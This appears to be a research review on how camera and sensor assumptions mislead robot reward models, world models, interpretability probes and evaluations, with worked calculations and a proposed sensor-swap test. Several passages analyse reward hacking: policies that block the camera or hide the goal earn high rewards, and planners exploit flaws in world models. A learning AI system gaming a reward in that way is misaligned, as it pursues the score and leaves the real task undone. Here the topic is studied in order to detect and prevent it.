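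The study tested three reward models on 723 real-robot tasks, each with two to six attempts that human evaluators had scored. It measured how often each model preferred the same attempt as the evaluator when comparing two attempts at a task. The models agreed with the evaluators 72 to 77 per cent of the time on picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 per cent of the time on tool-use tasks, where guessing would give 50. In a separate example, a robot told to avoid a bowl lifted a lid and knocked it into the bowl, and all three models still gave high rewards.

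Tian and colleagues argue that people can judge these attempts accurately without signals such as touch, force and sound, so the lack of them is not the real problem. The *Robo-Dopamine* model, one of their three, still gave high rewards to bad behaviour even though it received three synchronised camera views.

Their experiment with added failure data is better evidence, because the images being scored stayed the same. They gave GVL, here running on GPT-5, examples of failures before asking it to score new attempts. Written descriptions hardly helped. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of a failed attempt raised it by about 10 per cent on pouring and tool use. The sensor therefore cannot have forced the errors that the examples corrected. The size of the gain is less certain, since the researchers drew the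 failure examples from the evaluation tasks and used human preferences to select the scores.

Two other experiments suggest the same. When Schroeder and colleagues trained SOLE-R1 without real failed attempts, policies exploited its scores much more often, even though its training still included artificially reversed videos. The average error of Lee and colleagues' smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points when they left out the failure examples they had created by changing instructions and shortening videos.

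The argument about human judges has two weaknesses. The evaluators ran their tests on real robots and may have seen the scene directly as well as through the robot's cameras, so their ability to judge without touch does not show that they could have judged from the camera images alone. Their scores also served as the correct answers, so a failure they missed would not have counted as a model's error.

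Extra views produced a gain of 9 percentage points in *Robo-Dopamine*, about as large as the gains from failure data. The results suggest that the two help with different types of error. Failure data help with spills, collisions and clumsy movements that the images show but the model does not penalise, and extra views help when something hides the outcome. The results don't show that missing failures matter more than missing views, because the gain from views was measured by classifying outcomes on three tasks and the gains from failure data by ranking attempts on hundreds.

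Adding blocked views to the failure data would help only if something in the video distinguished them from real grasps, such as the path the gripper took. If nothing did, the model would learn to give a lower score to every image that looked like a grasp, whether or not the gripper held the cup. That would lower v in the earlier calculation, but blocking would still earn 0.35 × (v − u) more than an honest attempt.

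## How planning and testing inside a world model repeat sensor errors

A robot with a world model can try out actions without moving. A planner proposes a series of movements, the world model predicts the images that would follow, and a reward model scores those images. After repeating this for many plans, the robot carries out the one with the highest score. Developers use the same loop to train policies and to estimate how often a finished policy would succeed. Every image after the first is a prediction, often called an imagined image. An error in either model can make the score wrong, and if both models learned from the same camera, they can share its errors.

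### Why the winning plan scores too high

Suppose that 100 plans are equally good and that each plan's score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, which is on average 2.5 standard deviations, or 12.5 points, too high. With 1,000 plans, the highest score is on average 16 points too high.

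Planning can still help. If the plans' true values also have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner is on average 8.9 points better than a typical plan, compared with 12.5 if the scores contained no error.

Averaging the scores of several separately trained models reduces their independent errors, but not an error that they all learned from the same sensor. The table shows how many points too high the top-scoring plan is rated when 100 equally good plans are compared. In both columns, a single model's error has a standard deviation of 5 points. In the last column, most of that error is shared by all the models. The shared part has a standard deviation of 4 points and the independent part has one of 3 points, which together give 5 because 4² + 3² = 5².

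| Models averaged | All error independent | Most error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 10.7 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 10.1 |

The last column never falls below 10 points, however many models a developer adds. An error that all the models share doesn't make them disagree, so developers, who often treat disagreement as a warning sign, can miss it.

Sensor errors often change which plan is chosen because they raise some plans' scores more than others. For example, a plan that ends with the gripper between the camera and the cup may score higher than a real grasp. If 1 per cent of random plans block the view and score higher in this way, the chance that a search includes at least one is about 10 per cent with 10 plans, 63 per cent with 100 and almost 100 per cent with 1,000. A more thorough search is therefore more likely to choose a plan that blocks the view, even if the world model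 predicts every image correctly.

### Scoring images of states that never occur

A world model can also predict an image that matches no real state. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) demonstrates this with a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, a hit in the middle of a target adds 20, and any other hit adds 10. The world model predicts each pixel from a small block of pixels around it in the previous image. In one version, the block is too small to include a bullet just below the target, so the model predicts the explosion incorrectly.

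Talvitie paired this world model with a reward function that detects the game's explosions and is correct for every image the game can produce. Planning failed because the function did not detect the malformed explosions in the model's images, so it gave no reward for hits. More real images could not have fixed this, because the malformed explosions never appear in them.

The remedy was to run the game and the world model side by side with the same actions, and to train the reward model to give each imagined image the reward that the real game gave at that step. Together with a similar correction to the world model's training, this made planning about as good as with a perfect world model. Talvitie also proves a bound on the error in a plan's predicted value:

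error ≤ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × E|R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ)|

Here sₜ is the real state at step t, zₜ is the imagined state after the same actions, R is the true reward, R̂ is the reward model's score, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The bound has no term for errors in the image, so a wrong image does no harm if the reward model gives it the right reward. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and actions do not depend on the current state.

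Talvitie restricted the model, not a sensor, but missing sensor information could have a similar effect. A world model trained on widely spaced frames might predict a cup halfway through the tray's wall, because no frame recorded the contact. Talvitie's remedy would help if the real rewards were correct. If they came from the same camera, a blocked view would still be rewarded as a grasp, and the reward model would learn to repeat that error on predicted images.

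### When a world model reverses a preference

A world model can be inaccurate and still rank policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation in terms of ranking. Let J_T(π) be the total discounted reward that policy π would earn if T gave the probabilities of the next state. The real dynamics T and the world model T′ are exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

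J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

Sensor noise can cause such a reversal. Suppose a knock displaces the springy wrist from the earlier example by 40 millimetres, and a grasp tolerates an error of up to 15 millimetres. The world model that learned too much damping predicts a displacement of 8 millimetres after ten steps, but the actual displacement is 24. The model predicts that a grasp will work after either ten or forty steps, so a planner using it chooses ten because that is faster, although only the grasp after forty steps would actually work.

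The paper proves that reversals are unavoidable whenever the available policies include all small variations of some policy, unless the world model gives every policy the same value or ranks all the policies exactly as reality does. This remains true even if the choice is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. For a finite list of policies, reversals may or may not occur, and the paper found no simple condition that determines whether they do.

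Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also asks when both differences in the definition can exceed a tolerance ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that T and T′ give to any outcome of a single step. No reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ) steps, is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

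With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only to 101 steps.

A sensor can put a lower limit on δ. In the earlier example, the image left a 70 per cent chance that the cup touched the tray's wall. Suppose a push jams the cup if the cup touches the wall and moves it freely otherwise. The best prediction is then a 70 per cent chance of jamming, but the true chance is zero if there is a gap between the cup and the wall. In that case δ is at least 0.7, and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is about two steps. More images from the same camera would not extend this horizon.

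The formula gives the safe horizon for the worst case, so planning beyond it does not necessarily lead to a large reversal. The proof that reversals are unavoidable also may not apply to this robot, because it requires policies that can vary their actions separately in every state. A robot that cannot tell two states apart must act the same way in both. The paper leaves such partly observed problems to later work.

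Optimising inside an imperfect world model can also improve real behaviour. *Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) generated 400 imagined attempts per task with the policy π0.5, and people picked out 25 to 50 successful ones. Training the policy on these raised its success rate with unfamiliar objects and instructions from 38.7 to 83.4 per cent. The human selection probably helped by removing visibly wrong attempts before the policy could learn from them.

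### Scenes that look the same and behave differently

Cameras do not measure mass, friction or viscosity, so a world model trained on images can lack the quantity that determines what an action will do. In *Physically Viable World Models*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes to show this. A ball rolls down a ramp into blocks, jelly walls or a cup of liquid, and a robot arm pushes a wall or pours from a glass. The researchers kept the camera and the geometry nearly fixed while they varied density, bounciness, friction, the height of contact, the amount of liquid and its viscosity, so a cup that looked the same could tip over or stay upright.

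They tested three kinds of predictor:

- GPT-5.5 received a still image and a question, with more or less description of the scene. It usually named the relevant effects, but often answered that the water-filled cup might tip when in the simulation it did. It also often missed that a single jelly wall would topple.
- LTX-2, a video generator, received the first frame and a description of what should happen. In its videos, collisions did not move the objects correctly and the water behaved erratically.
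- V-JEPA 2-AC, whose sense of direction depended on the camera's position in an earlier test, planned pushes against a wall. Its plans did not adapt reliably when the wall was concrete.

Thorpe and colleagues conclude that training on observations alone cannot settle such cases, because several physical systems fit the same images. They give examples of failures but no failure rates, and only some of the failures are due to hidden quantities. Neither the image of the two jelly walls nor the most detailed description indicated that the table was slippery, so an uncertain answer was reasonable. LTX-2's faulty collisions were the model's own errors and were not forced by the image.

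Models also seem to make errors of judgement. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a larger test, *What-If World*, which contains 319 pairs of prompts that differ in one physical variable. None of the nine models tested scored above 52 per cent. The prompts specify the change, so a missing sensor reading cannot explain most of these failures.

When the quantity really is hidden, a robot can act to reveal it. In a simulated demonstration by Thorpe and colleagues, a robot first makes a standard pour. Software then searches for the viscosity that best reproduces how fast the second glass fills, how much liquid stays behind and how much spills. The robot uses this estimate to pour half a glass. Without it, a planner would have no basis for choosing how long to pour, because honey needs a longer pour than water.

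### Comparing imagined and real success rates

Testing a policy on a real robot is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 2,500 attempts that took 100 hours of human work. Developers therefore let the policy act inside a video world model. The policy receives a real first image and chooses actions, the world model predicts the next images, and the policy responds to those. A person or another model then judges whether the attempt succeeded. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that this method preserved the ranking of policies, although realistic contact with objects remained difficult.

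Several later studies report close agreement between imagined and real success rates, usually as a correlation, where 1 means that the two lie on a straight line. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88 across a varied set of policies, and *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 for three policies on four tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies with 90 attempts each. With only six policies, an approximate 95 per cent interval for that figure runs from 0.85 to 0.998. That study also replayed each policy's recorded actions, so it did not test how the policies would respond to imagined images.

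Imagined success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong, because adding a constant to every imagined rate, or halving every one, leaves r unchanged. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest real-robot comparison here, covering eight versions of a policy and more than 1,600 real trials. The world model ranked the policies well but predicted success rates that were too low. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), two world models made the tasks too easy, so the predicted rates were too high. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces a similar bias to imagined grasps that succeed when the real ones fail. For a policy that never succeeds, the line fitted to its baseline models' predictions gives a success rate of 8.7 per cent.

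The correlation also depends on which policies the researchers include. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. Training a policy inside the world model tends to produce this kind of policy.

### What a fixed camera hides

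Of these studies, Guo and colleagues' most clearly changed the cameras between training and testing. They trained their world model on DROID, then set up their own robot with two outside cameras in new, random positions. In attempts simulated by the world model, three policies followed instructions about as often as in reality, but the model tended to underestimate how often they completed the task. DROID's outside cameras also stood in varied positions, so the model had already learned from many viewpoints. The researchers did not compare the same policies before and after a camera moved, so their results do not show how much the new positions reduced accuracy.

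Choromanski and colleagues changed the background and added distractor toys and new objects, but used the same four cameras throughout. For one policy, imagined and real success had a correlation of 0.86 across these changes. The correlations in *PlayWorld*, *ProWorld* and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* were calculated across policies or tasks, not camera positions. They support using a world model to choose between policies under conditions like those tested, but provide little evidence about what happens when a camera moves.

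An evaluation could miss such a failure because the policy and the world model make the same mistake. In the earlier example, suppose both learned from the camera above the table before someone knocked the camera, and the real gripper now misses the cup. Because the world model learned the same link between pixels and movements as the policy, it would predict that the gripper reaches the cup, and the reward model would score a success. None of these studies tested this case, but V-JEPA 2-AC's rotated axes show that a world model can make this kind of error.

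The missing effect can be large. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) compares a policy that has a wrist camera with one that has only a scene camera. Their success rates differed by about 5 percentage points under normal conditions. When the scene camera's view changed, the first policy's success rate fell by 19.0 points and the second's fell by 67.2. A world model that reproduced both normal success rates exactly would still not reveal this difference.

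Agreement can also break down after a smaller change than a new camera position. *GroundedDream* (2026) kept the policy fixed and moved only the starting position of a bowl in two simulated tasks. The average error in one world model's estimated success rate rose from 12 to 28 points. With extra training to match the physical dynamics, the error was 6 points in both conditions, so the loss of accuracy was avoidable in that case.

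Training with varied cameras might provide similar protection against a moved camera. In *ViewDreamer*, Mao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on recordings in which the number, placement and order of the cameras varied. Although it never trained on more than three views at once, it predicted four more accurately than the comparison models did. Policies built on it also handled new viewpoints better. They measured the quality of the predicted video and the policies' success, but not whether imagined success rates stay accurate after a camera moves.

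## Whether interpretability can find a sensor assumption

A world model that learned from the same camera as a policy may hide the policy's mistakes, so a developer might examine the policy's internal computations instead. Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute from an input. Their simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property of an image, such as the make of the camera, from a frozen model's activations. If the probe beats guessing on new images, the activations contain information about that property.

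### Camera traces in image encoders

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) used probes to look for sensor properties in 47 image encoders, a component that VLAs normally contain. Of the 47 encoders, 24 had learned to match images with captions (as CLIP does), 11 had learned to classify labelled photos, and 12 had learned from images alone (self-supervised training).

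To study image processing, the researchers altered ordinary photos. In separate tests, they gave each photo one of six JPEG compression settings, three levels of sharpening, three sizes or four methods of interpolation. Many of these changes are hard to see. On the best image–text encoders, probes identified the compression, sharpening and resizing more than 80 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 17 per cent for compression and 33 per cent for each of the other two. Scores were generally lowest on the self-supervised encoders.

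Camera settings are harder to study because the content of a photo can reveal them. People usually photograph birds with a long lens, so a probe could predict focal length by recognising birds. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photos from Flickr with their recorded camera data and blanked out the central 95 per cent of each image. The encoders could then no longer recognise objects in a standard test, but the probes still predicted the camera's make and model, and settings such as exposure time, aperture and focal length, clearly better than guessing.

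Guessing among nine manufacturers would be right 11 per cent of the time. Probes identified the manufacturer with more than 20 per cent accuracy on every image–text encoder, more than 25 per cent on many and more than 30 per cent on some. Accuracy stayed below 20 per cent on some encoders trained with labels and never passed 30 per cent on a self-supervised encoder. The probes still usually named the wrong manufacturer, but masking had left only a twentieth of each image, so these scores probably understate what an encoder retains from a whole image. Scores were higher without masking, though some of that gain probably came from the images' content.

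The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera, to keep the content fixed without hiding it. Both photos in a pair were taken from the same angle with automatic exposure and white balance. Given one photo as a query, an encoder had to rank its partner as more similar than any of the distractors. The best encoders were almost always right when the distractors came from the partner's camera type, but an encoder's accuracy could fall from near perfect to below 85 per cent when they came from the query's. Every encoder did worse in this second condition, and the image–text encoders lost the most. The two types of camera differ in lens, sensor and ISP, so the test doesn't show which of these caused the drop.

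Ramos and colleagues suspected that augmentation, the practice of altering training images at random, explained the differences between training methods. Self-supervised training usually alters colour and sharpness heavily, while image–text training usually doesn't. They trained an image–text encoder with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur. Augmentation greatly weakened the traces of image processing and their effect on classification, but it weakened the camera traces less, and less consistently. It can't be the whole explanation, since SigLIP, an image–text encoder trained without heavy augmentation, also retains relatively little about compression.

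### Why encoders keep the traces

The same group tested another cause in a follow-up, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026). They argue that encoders learn camera traces because the traces help predict what a photo shows. They assigned one of 22 compression settings to each class of object in a training set, then varied the probability that a photo received its class's setting. When compression was unrelated to class, a probe for the compression setting scored close to chance. As the link grew stronger, the probe became more accurate and compression interfered more with classification. Probes for resizing, camera make and aperture also improved, although the researchers had linked only compression to the classes.

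Links between camera settings and topic also occur naturally. In about 40 million captioned web photos with camera data, pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues trained encoders on three sets of 6.4 million of these photos, in which the link was stronger than usual, typical or weaker. When the link was stronger, the camera type consistently interfered more with matching photos of the same scene. The probe results were inconclusive, so a probe's accuracy at predicting camera settings was a poor guide to how much the camera affected the encoder's behaviour.

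### Information a model contains and information it uses

A probe can succeed on information that the rest of the model ignores. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues developed for language models: find the direction in the activations that carries the property, remove it and measure how the model's behaviour changes. For activations a with average ā, and a direction v of length 1, the edit is

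a′ = a − [v · (a − ā)] v

Every input then has the same value along v, and the rest of the activations are unchanged. In activation steering, the researcher instead adds a multiple of v to make the model behave as if the property had changed. For a policy, the output to watch is the gripper's movement.

Stojnić and colleagues ran a related test on released encoders. They added a linear layer and trained it to make the compression setting hard to predict. Compression then interfered less with classification, which suggests that the removed information had been affecting the output. But they also trained the layer to push apart images with the same compression setting, which directly changes the similarities between images, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of removing the information.

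*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) gives the clearest example of the difference between containing information and using it. Ding rendered scenes with two spheres and moved the camera around them, adjusting its focal length and orientation so that the spheres' centres stayed at the same pixels. In all eight image models tested, a linear probe recovered the viewing direction to within 7 degrees. So did a small network that received only measurements of the spheres and their shadows. At camera positions outside the range used to train the probes, that network's error rose to 63 degrees, while the probes on seven of the eight models stayed within about 8 degrees, so those models contained more than the measurements given to the network.

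Ding then edited one of the models, the image generator PixArt-α, at a layer where a plane in the activations encoded the viewing direction. The table shows the error of probes at later layers.

| Edit | Error one layer later | Error at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7° | 7.1° |
| Viewing-direction plane removed | 36.6° | 13.1° |
| Six other directions removed, with slightly more variance | 8.8° | 8.2° |
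| Random plane removed | 7.0° | 7.0° |

Later layers evidently got much of their information about the view from this plane. Yet when Ding set the plane to a view rotated by 90 or 180 degrees and let the model generate an image, the view turned by at most 7 degrees. The edit instead changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the texture of the floor. It affected only the activations that correspond to the spheres, but the floor, shadows and background also determine the viewpoint. The steering test covered only eight images and doesn't rule out that a different edit could work.

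Ding's result is a reason to be cautious about tests that don't check the model's output. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) shifted a vision-language model's activations along a probe's direction for an object's position, then checked whether the position the probe read out had changed. The paper treats this as strong evidence that the model uses the direction, but the model's answers could still depend on something else. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for world models. An edit must produce the intended sequence of predictions, and its effect must differ from that of no edit, a random edit or an edit towards the wrong target.

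### What researchers have looked for in robot models

Most interpretability work on VLAs concerns objects and movements. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) list earlier studies that edited activations to change a robot's speed, lifting height, grip or choice of object. They also study five VLAs themselves, using more than 520 sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, has a recognisable meaning. Grant and colleagues identified 79 concepts this way, all related to manipulation.

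A sparse autoencoder can leave out a small part of a policy's activations that the policy needs. When Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the planned actions, the autoencoder reproduced more than 95 per cent of their variance. But when the reproduced activations replaced the originals, the policy's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. A camera's effect could be in the part that the autoencoder leaves out. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) also warns against expecting a policy's features to separate cleanly.

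Grant and colleagues point out that if a cup always stood in the same place during training, editing one feature can't show whether that feature represents the cup or the place. They therefore recorded all the activations at two layers of the policy's action-generating part during one task and inserted them while the robot faced another scene. π0.5 followed the recorded task's path in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the inserted activations replaced those for every planned action at every step. In a test on a real arm, the researchers moved a block by 10 to 15 centimetres, and in all 50 attempts the arm went to the block's old position, so the inserted activations evidently specified a place rather than an object. The researchers didn't move the camera, so their results don't show how much that place depends on the camera's position.

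*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) found a feature for a sensor parameter in MolmoBot, a VLA trained on simulated data with known camera positions. The feature varied with the camera's position relative to the robot, including whether the camera was to the left or right. The paper's method gives each feature several coordinates instead of one, which suits quantities such as position. The researchers did not edit the camera feature, so it is unknown whether it affects the robot's movements. They did edit object features in another VLA, and in all 60 trials the robot went for the object they had chosen instead of the one in the instruction. The same kind of edit could test the camera feature.

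The theory also tends to leave out the sensor. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantities that a probe can target as functions ψ(x) of the physical state x, and writes the observation as o = h(x). The camera is part of h, which is fixed, so a probe in this framework can target a cup's height but not the camera's focal length. Writing the functions as ψ(x, φ) and h(x, φ), where φ is the sensor parameters, would remove this restriction.

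Probes of world models have mostly targeted positions, such as those of the moving agent, a block, a cube and the gripper in *LeWorldModel* (2026). *Beyond Prediction Gain* (2026) instead tests a camera change directly. Researchers rendered 320 simulated movements with the camera in its original pose and again in a changed one, keeping the physical movement identical. All 320 of the model's codes changed, but the paper's measure of how well the codes reflect the robot's actions barely moved, from 0.744 to 0.763, a difference that could be due to chance. Editing where the object ended up instead changed the measure to 0.989. So the one camera change they tried affected every code without much affecting the property the researchers cared about.

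*Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) measures how far a new set-up, such as one with a rotated camera, shifts the features in a policy's own encoder, and compares that shift with the policy's actual failures. For four policies, the shift in the wrist camera's features helped to rank set-ups by how much the policy's success rate fell, but it missed failures with physical causes. When used to predict whether a set-up would cause a significant drop, it beat always guessing the more common outcome for only one policy, with 87 per cent accuracy against 79 per cent.

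### Looking inside reward models

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) believed their paper, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, was the first to apply neural-network interpretability to reward models. They used saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the model's score. To make one, a researcher either calculates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, or blurs one region at a time and records the effect. Michaud et al. then tested the hypotheses they drew from the maps with counterfactual inputs, which are images edited by hand to change one thing.

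In a simple grid game, an agent earned a reward for moving onto a goal square, and doing so hid the square from view. The saliency map suggested that the reward model used only the image after the move. Michaud and colleagues suspected that it had learned to give a reward whenever no goal was visible. When they deleted the goal from an image, the model scored the image close to 1, although the agent had not reached the goal. This resembles the blocked view of the cup. A policy that could hide or destroy the goal would earn the reward without reaching the goal.

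The same methods revealed a shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the reward model relied mainly on the score shown on the screen. In Breakout, the displayed score changes one step after the reward, so the model could not use it for prediction and relied on the ball instead. When the researchers removed the score from Seaquest, the model's output became much noisier. A policy trained on that output still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

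Saliency maps treat all changes in the score as equally important, even though only some of them affect which policy is best. Doubling all rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, but a small change that swaps the two best outcomes alters it. If a map highlighted the tray's shadow in a robot's reward model, it would show that the shadow affects the score, but not that a policy would learn to exploit it.

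Later work has extended both approaches. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) uses whole alternative trajectories instead of single edited inputs. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into a reward model for language so that developers can adjust the weight of individual features. Neither paper looks for a sensor parameter. A researcher could easily make a counterfactual input for a camera by darkening or enlarging a recorded video, and then compare the scores.

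### What a constant leaves behind

Training a probe requires examples that differ in the property it predicts. If every training image came from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, those images can't be used to train a probe for focal length. A researcher can add images from another camera afterwards, but the results may be misleading.

Suppose the policy contains the rule from the earlier example, distance = 60 / width in pixels. The researcher runs it on images of cups spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8 metres away, half taken with a focal length of 600 pixels and half with 900. The cups are 75 to 150 pixels wide at the shorter focal length and 112.5 to 225 pixels wide at the longer one. A probe that receives only the width, and answers "900" whenever it exceeds 112.5 pixels, is right 83 per cent of the time. The policy has no variable for focal length, and its problem is that it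 makes no allowance for it. But removing the direction that the probe relies on would remove the width and ruin the distance estimates, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the policy uses the focal length.

The assumption lies in the constant 60, which the rule uses for every input. Reading 60 from the weights would not be enough to identify the assumption, because the number combines the focal length with the cup's width. The springy wrist's coefficient of 0.855 likewise combines real damping with the effect of sensor noise. In both cases an engineer needs a fact about the sensor that the model doesn't contain. A large network is harder to interpret, because it may have no single weight that corresponds to the 60.

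A property that never varied in a model's main training can still have a direction in its activations. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Probes could tell past from present tense in other sentences 78 to 83 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They scored about the same on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from word representations that the models had learned in earlier training. When models trained on the mixed-tense data started from random word representations, the probes scored only 60 to 63 per cent.

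A VLA could be in the same position. Its encoder may distinguish lenses because it trained on web photos from many cameras, while the part that chooses actions has learned from one camera and does not correct for the lens. A probe for focal length would then succeed even though the policy still assumed a fixed lens.

Probes and edits are better suited to assumptions that come from correlation, because the sensor property varied in training and representing it was useful. A good test case would be the policy Xing and colleagues trained, which chose its task by the camera's viewpoint. If removing the viewpoint direction from the policy's activations made the robot follow the instruction, that would both locate the assumption and show that the policy used it. None of these interpretability studies ran that experiment. The closest is *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action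 Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026), which trains VLAs to avoid such shortcuts. After this training, the activations that determine the action grouped images more by what the task required than by how they looked.

Repairing a model can provide evidence that probing it can't. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) argues that small linear corrections to a VLA's image encoder can restore its performance after a change of viewpoint. If so, much of what the policy learned about the task still applies after the change, and the error comes mainly from how the encoder represents the new view. But the correction shows only what must change for one new camera, and the developer needs data from that camera to train the correction.

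### When the measurement changes the model

If a simple probe finds nothing, a researcher might try a more powerful one or fine-tune the whole model to predict the property. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can wrongly suggest either that the original model represented the property or that it didn't. The study used physics simulations, not cameras or robots.

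One of their models had learned to predict planetary orbits. A linear probe on the frozen model estimated the gravitational force in unfamiliar systems with a correlation of 0.91 to the true values. After the researchers fine-tuned the whole model to predict the force from a small dataset in which every star had the same mass, the correlation fell to 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the model's information about speed and distance from the star, which it needed for other systems.

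In a simulation of exploding stars, fine-tuning had the opposite effect. The original models predicted the explosions poorly, and a linear probe on the frozen activations estimated the energy with an average error of 140 per cent. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent. Internò and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model had learned the answer during the test, so its score revealed little about the original.

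They also warn against powerful probes, but their results give less reason for concern about these. In the orbit test, a small neural network trained on the frozen activations reached a correlation of 0.88, close to the linear probe's 0.91. Such a probe can't damage the model, because the weights stay the same, but it may compute an answer that the model never computed.

Fine-tuning a one-camera policy on images labelled with their focal length would carry the same risk as the test on exploding stars. The fine-tuned policy might predict focal length well because the new labels taught it to, even though the original policy could not correct for a different lens. Using a simple probe on the frozen model avoids that error, but not the one in the cup example.

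## Whether evaluation can find a sensor assumption

Researchers use probes and edits to look for a sensor assumption inside the model. An evaluation can find one from the outputs alone, but only if something about the sensor changes. In the usual test, developers train the model on some recordings and measure its error on the rest, which come from the same sensor.

Take the earlier rule for estimating the cup's distance and one that allows for the lens:

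- rule A: distance = 60 / width in pixels
- rule B: distance = focal length × 0.1 / width in pixels

Rule B reads the focal length from the camera's record. With the 600-pixel lens, the two rules are the same formula, so they score the same on any number of held-out images. With the 900-pixel lens, only rule B still gives the right distance. A model with a sensor assumption can even score better on a held-out test than one without it. For the springy wrist, the noise-biased coefficient predicted the next reading better than the true one did.

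If the data come from many cameras, a developer can test the model on an unfamiliar sensor by holding back all the data from one camera instead of a random share from each. But that camera probably also filmed a different room and different objects, so a larger error could have several causes.

### A sensor-swap test

A sensor-swap test changes one sensor property and keeps everything else the same:

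1. Fix the model's weights, instruction and random seed, and restore the same scene for each sensor setting. A simulator can do this exactly. On a real table, an engineer can fit the second camera to the same mount while the objects stay in place.
2. Choose one sensor parameter and write down what an ideal model would do. The reward for the same attempt should stay the same, and so should the cup's estimated distance and the gripper's target. A predicted image should change with the camera, so compare it with the next real image from that camera.
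3. Run the test with a change of zero. The software that alters the sensor runs as usual but alters nothing, so any difference comes from randomness or a bug.
4. Check that the new readings still contain the answer, which they may not if the new camera gives two different paints the same colour.
5. Give the model both readings of each scene and compare its scores, predictions and first actions. Then let the robot carry out the whole task with each setting and compare success rates.
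6. Repeat with changes of several sizes, in both directions.

If the model takes the camera's calibration as an input, each change needs two runs, one with the updated calibration and one with the old calibration.

The last step can identify the assumption as well as detect it. On a log-log plot of estimated distance against focal length, a model that allows for the lens gives a slope of 0, and rule A gives −1. Depth Anything V2's estimates fell to 0.35 of their original values at a threefold zoom, which is a slope of log 0.35 / log 3 = −0.96. Even if a probe found information about the lens in that model, the slope shows that this information hardly affects the output.

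### How many trials a comparison needs

Success rates vary by chance, so a small test can miss a real loss. To compare success rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of trials per condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 80 to 70 per cent,

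n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

Detecting a fall to 60 per cent takes about 80 trials per condition, and detecting a fall to 75 per cent takes about 1,090. Cowling's 40 attempts in each kind of light could therefore detect only a large effect.

Running both conditions from the same starting positions can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the swap turns success into failure for 12 per cent of starting positions and failure into success for 2 per cent. The net fall is still 10 points, but about 110 pairs of trials are enough to detect it, because only pairs with different outcomes help measure the change. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses such pairs to compare policies on 1,506 shared tasks. Under camera changes, one of the paper's own policies succeeded on 71 tasks where the baseline failed, and failed on 9 where the baseline succeeded. A split that uneven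 is very unlikely to arise by chance. In a second comparison the split was 31 to 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

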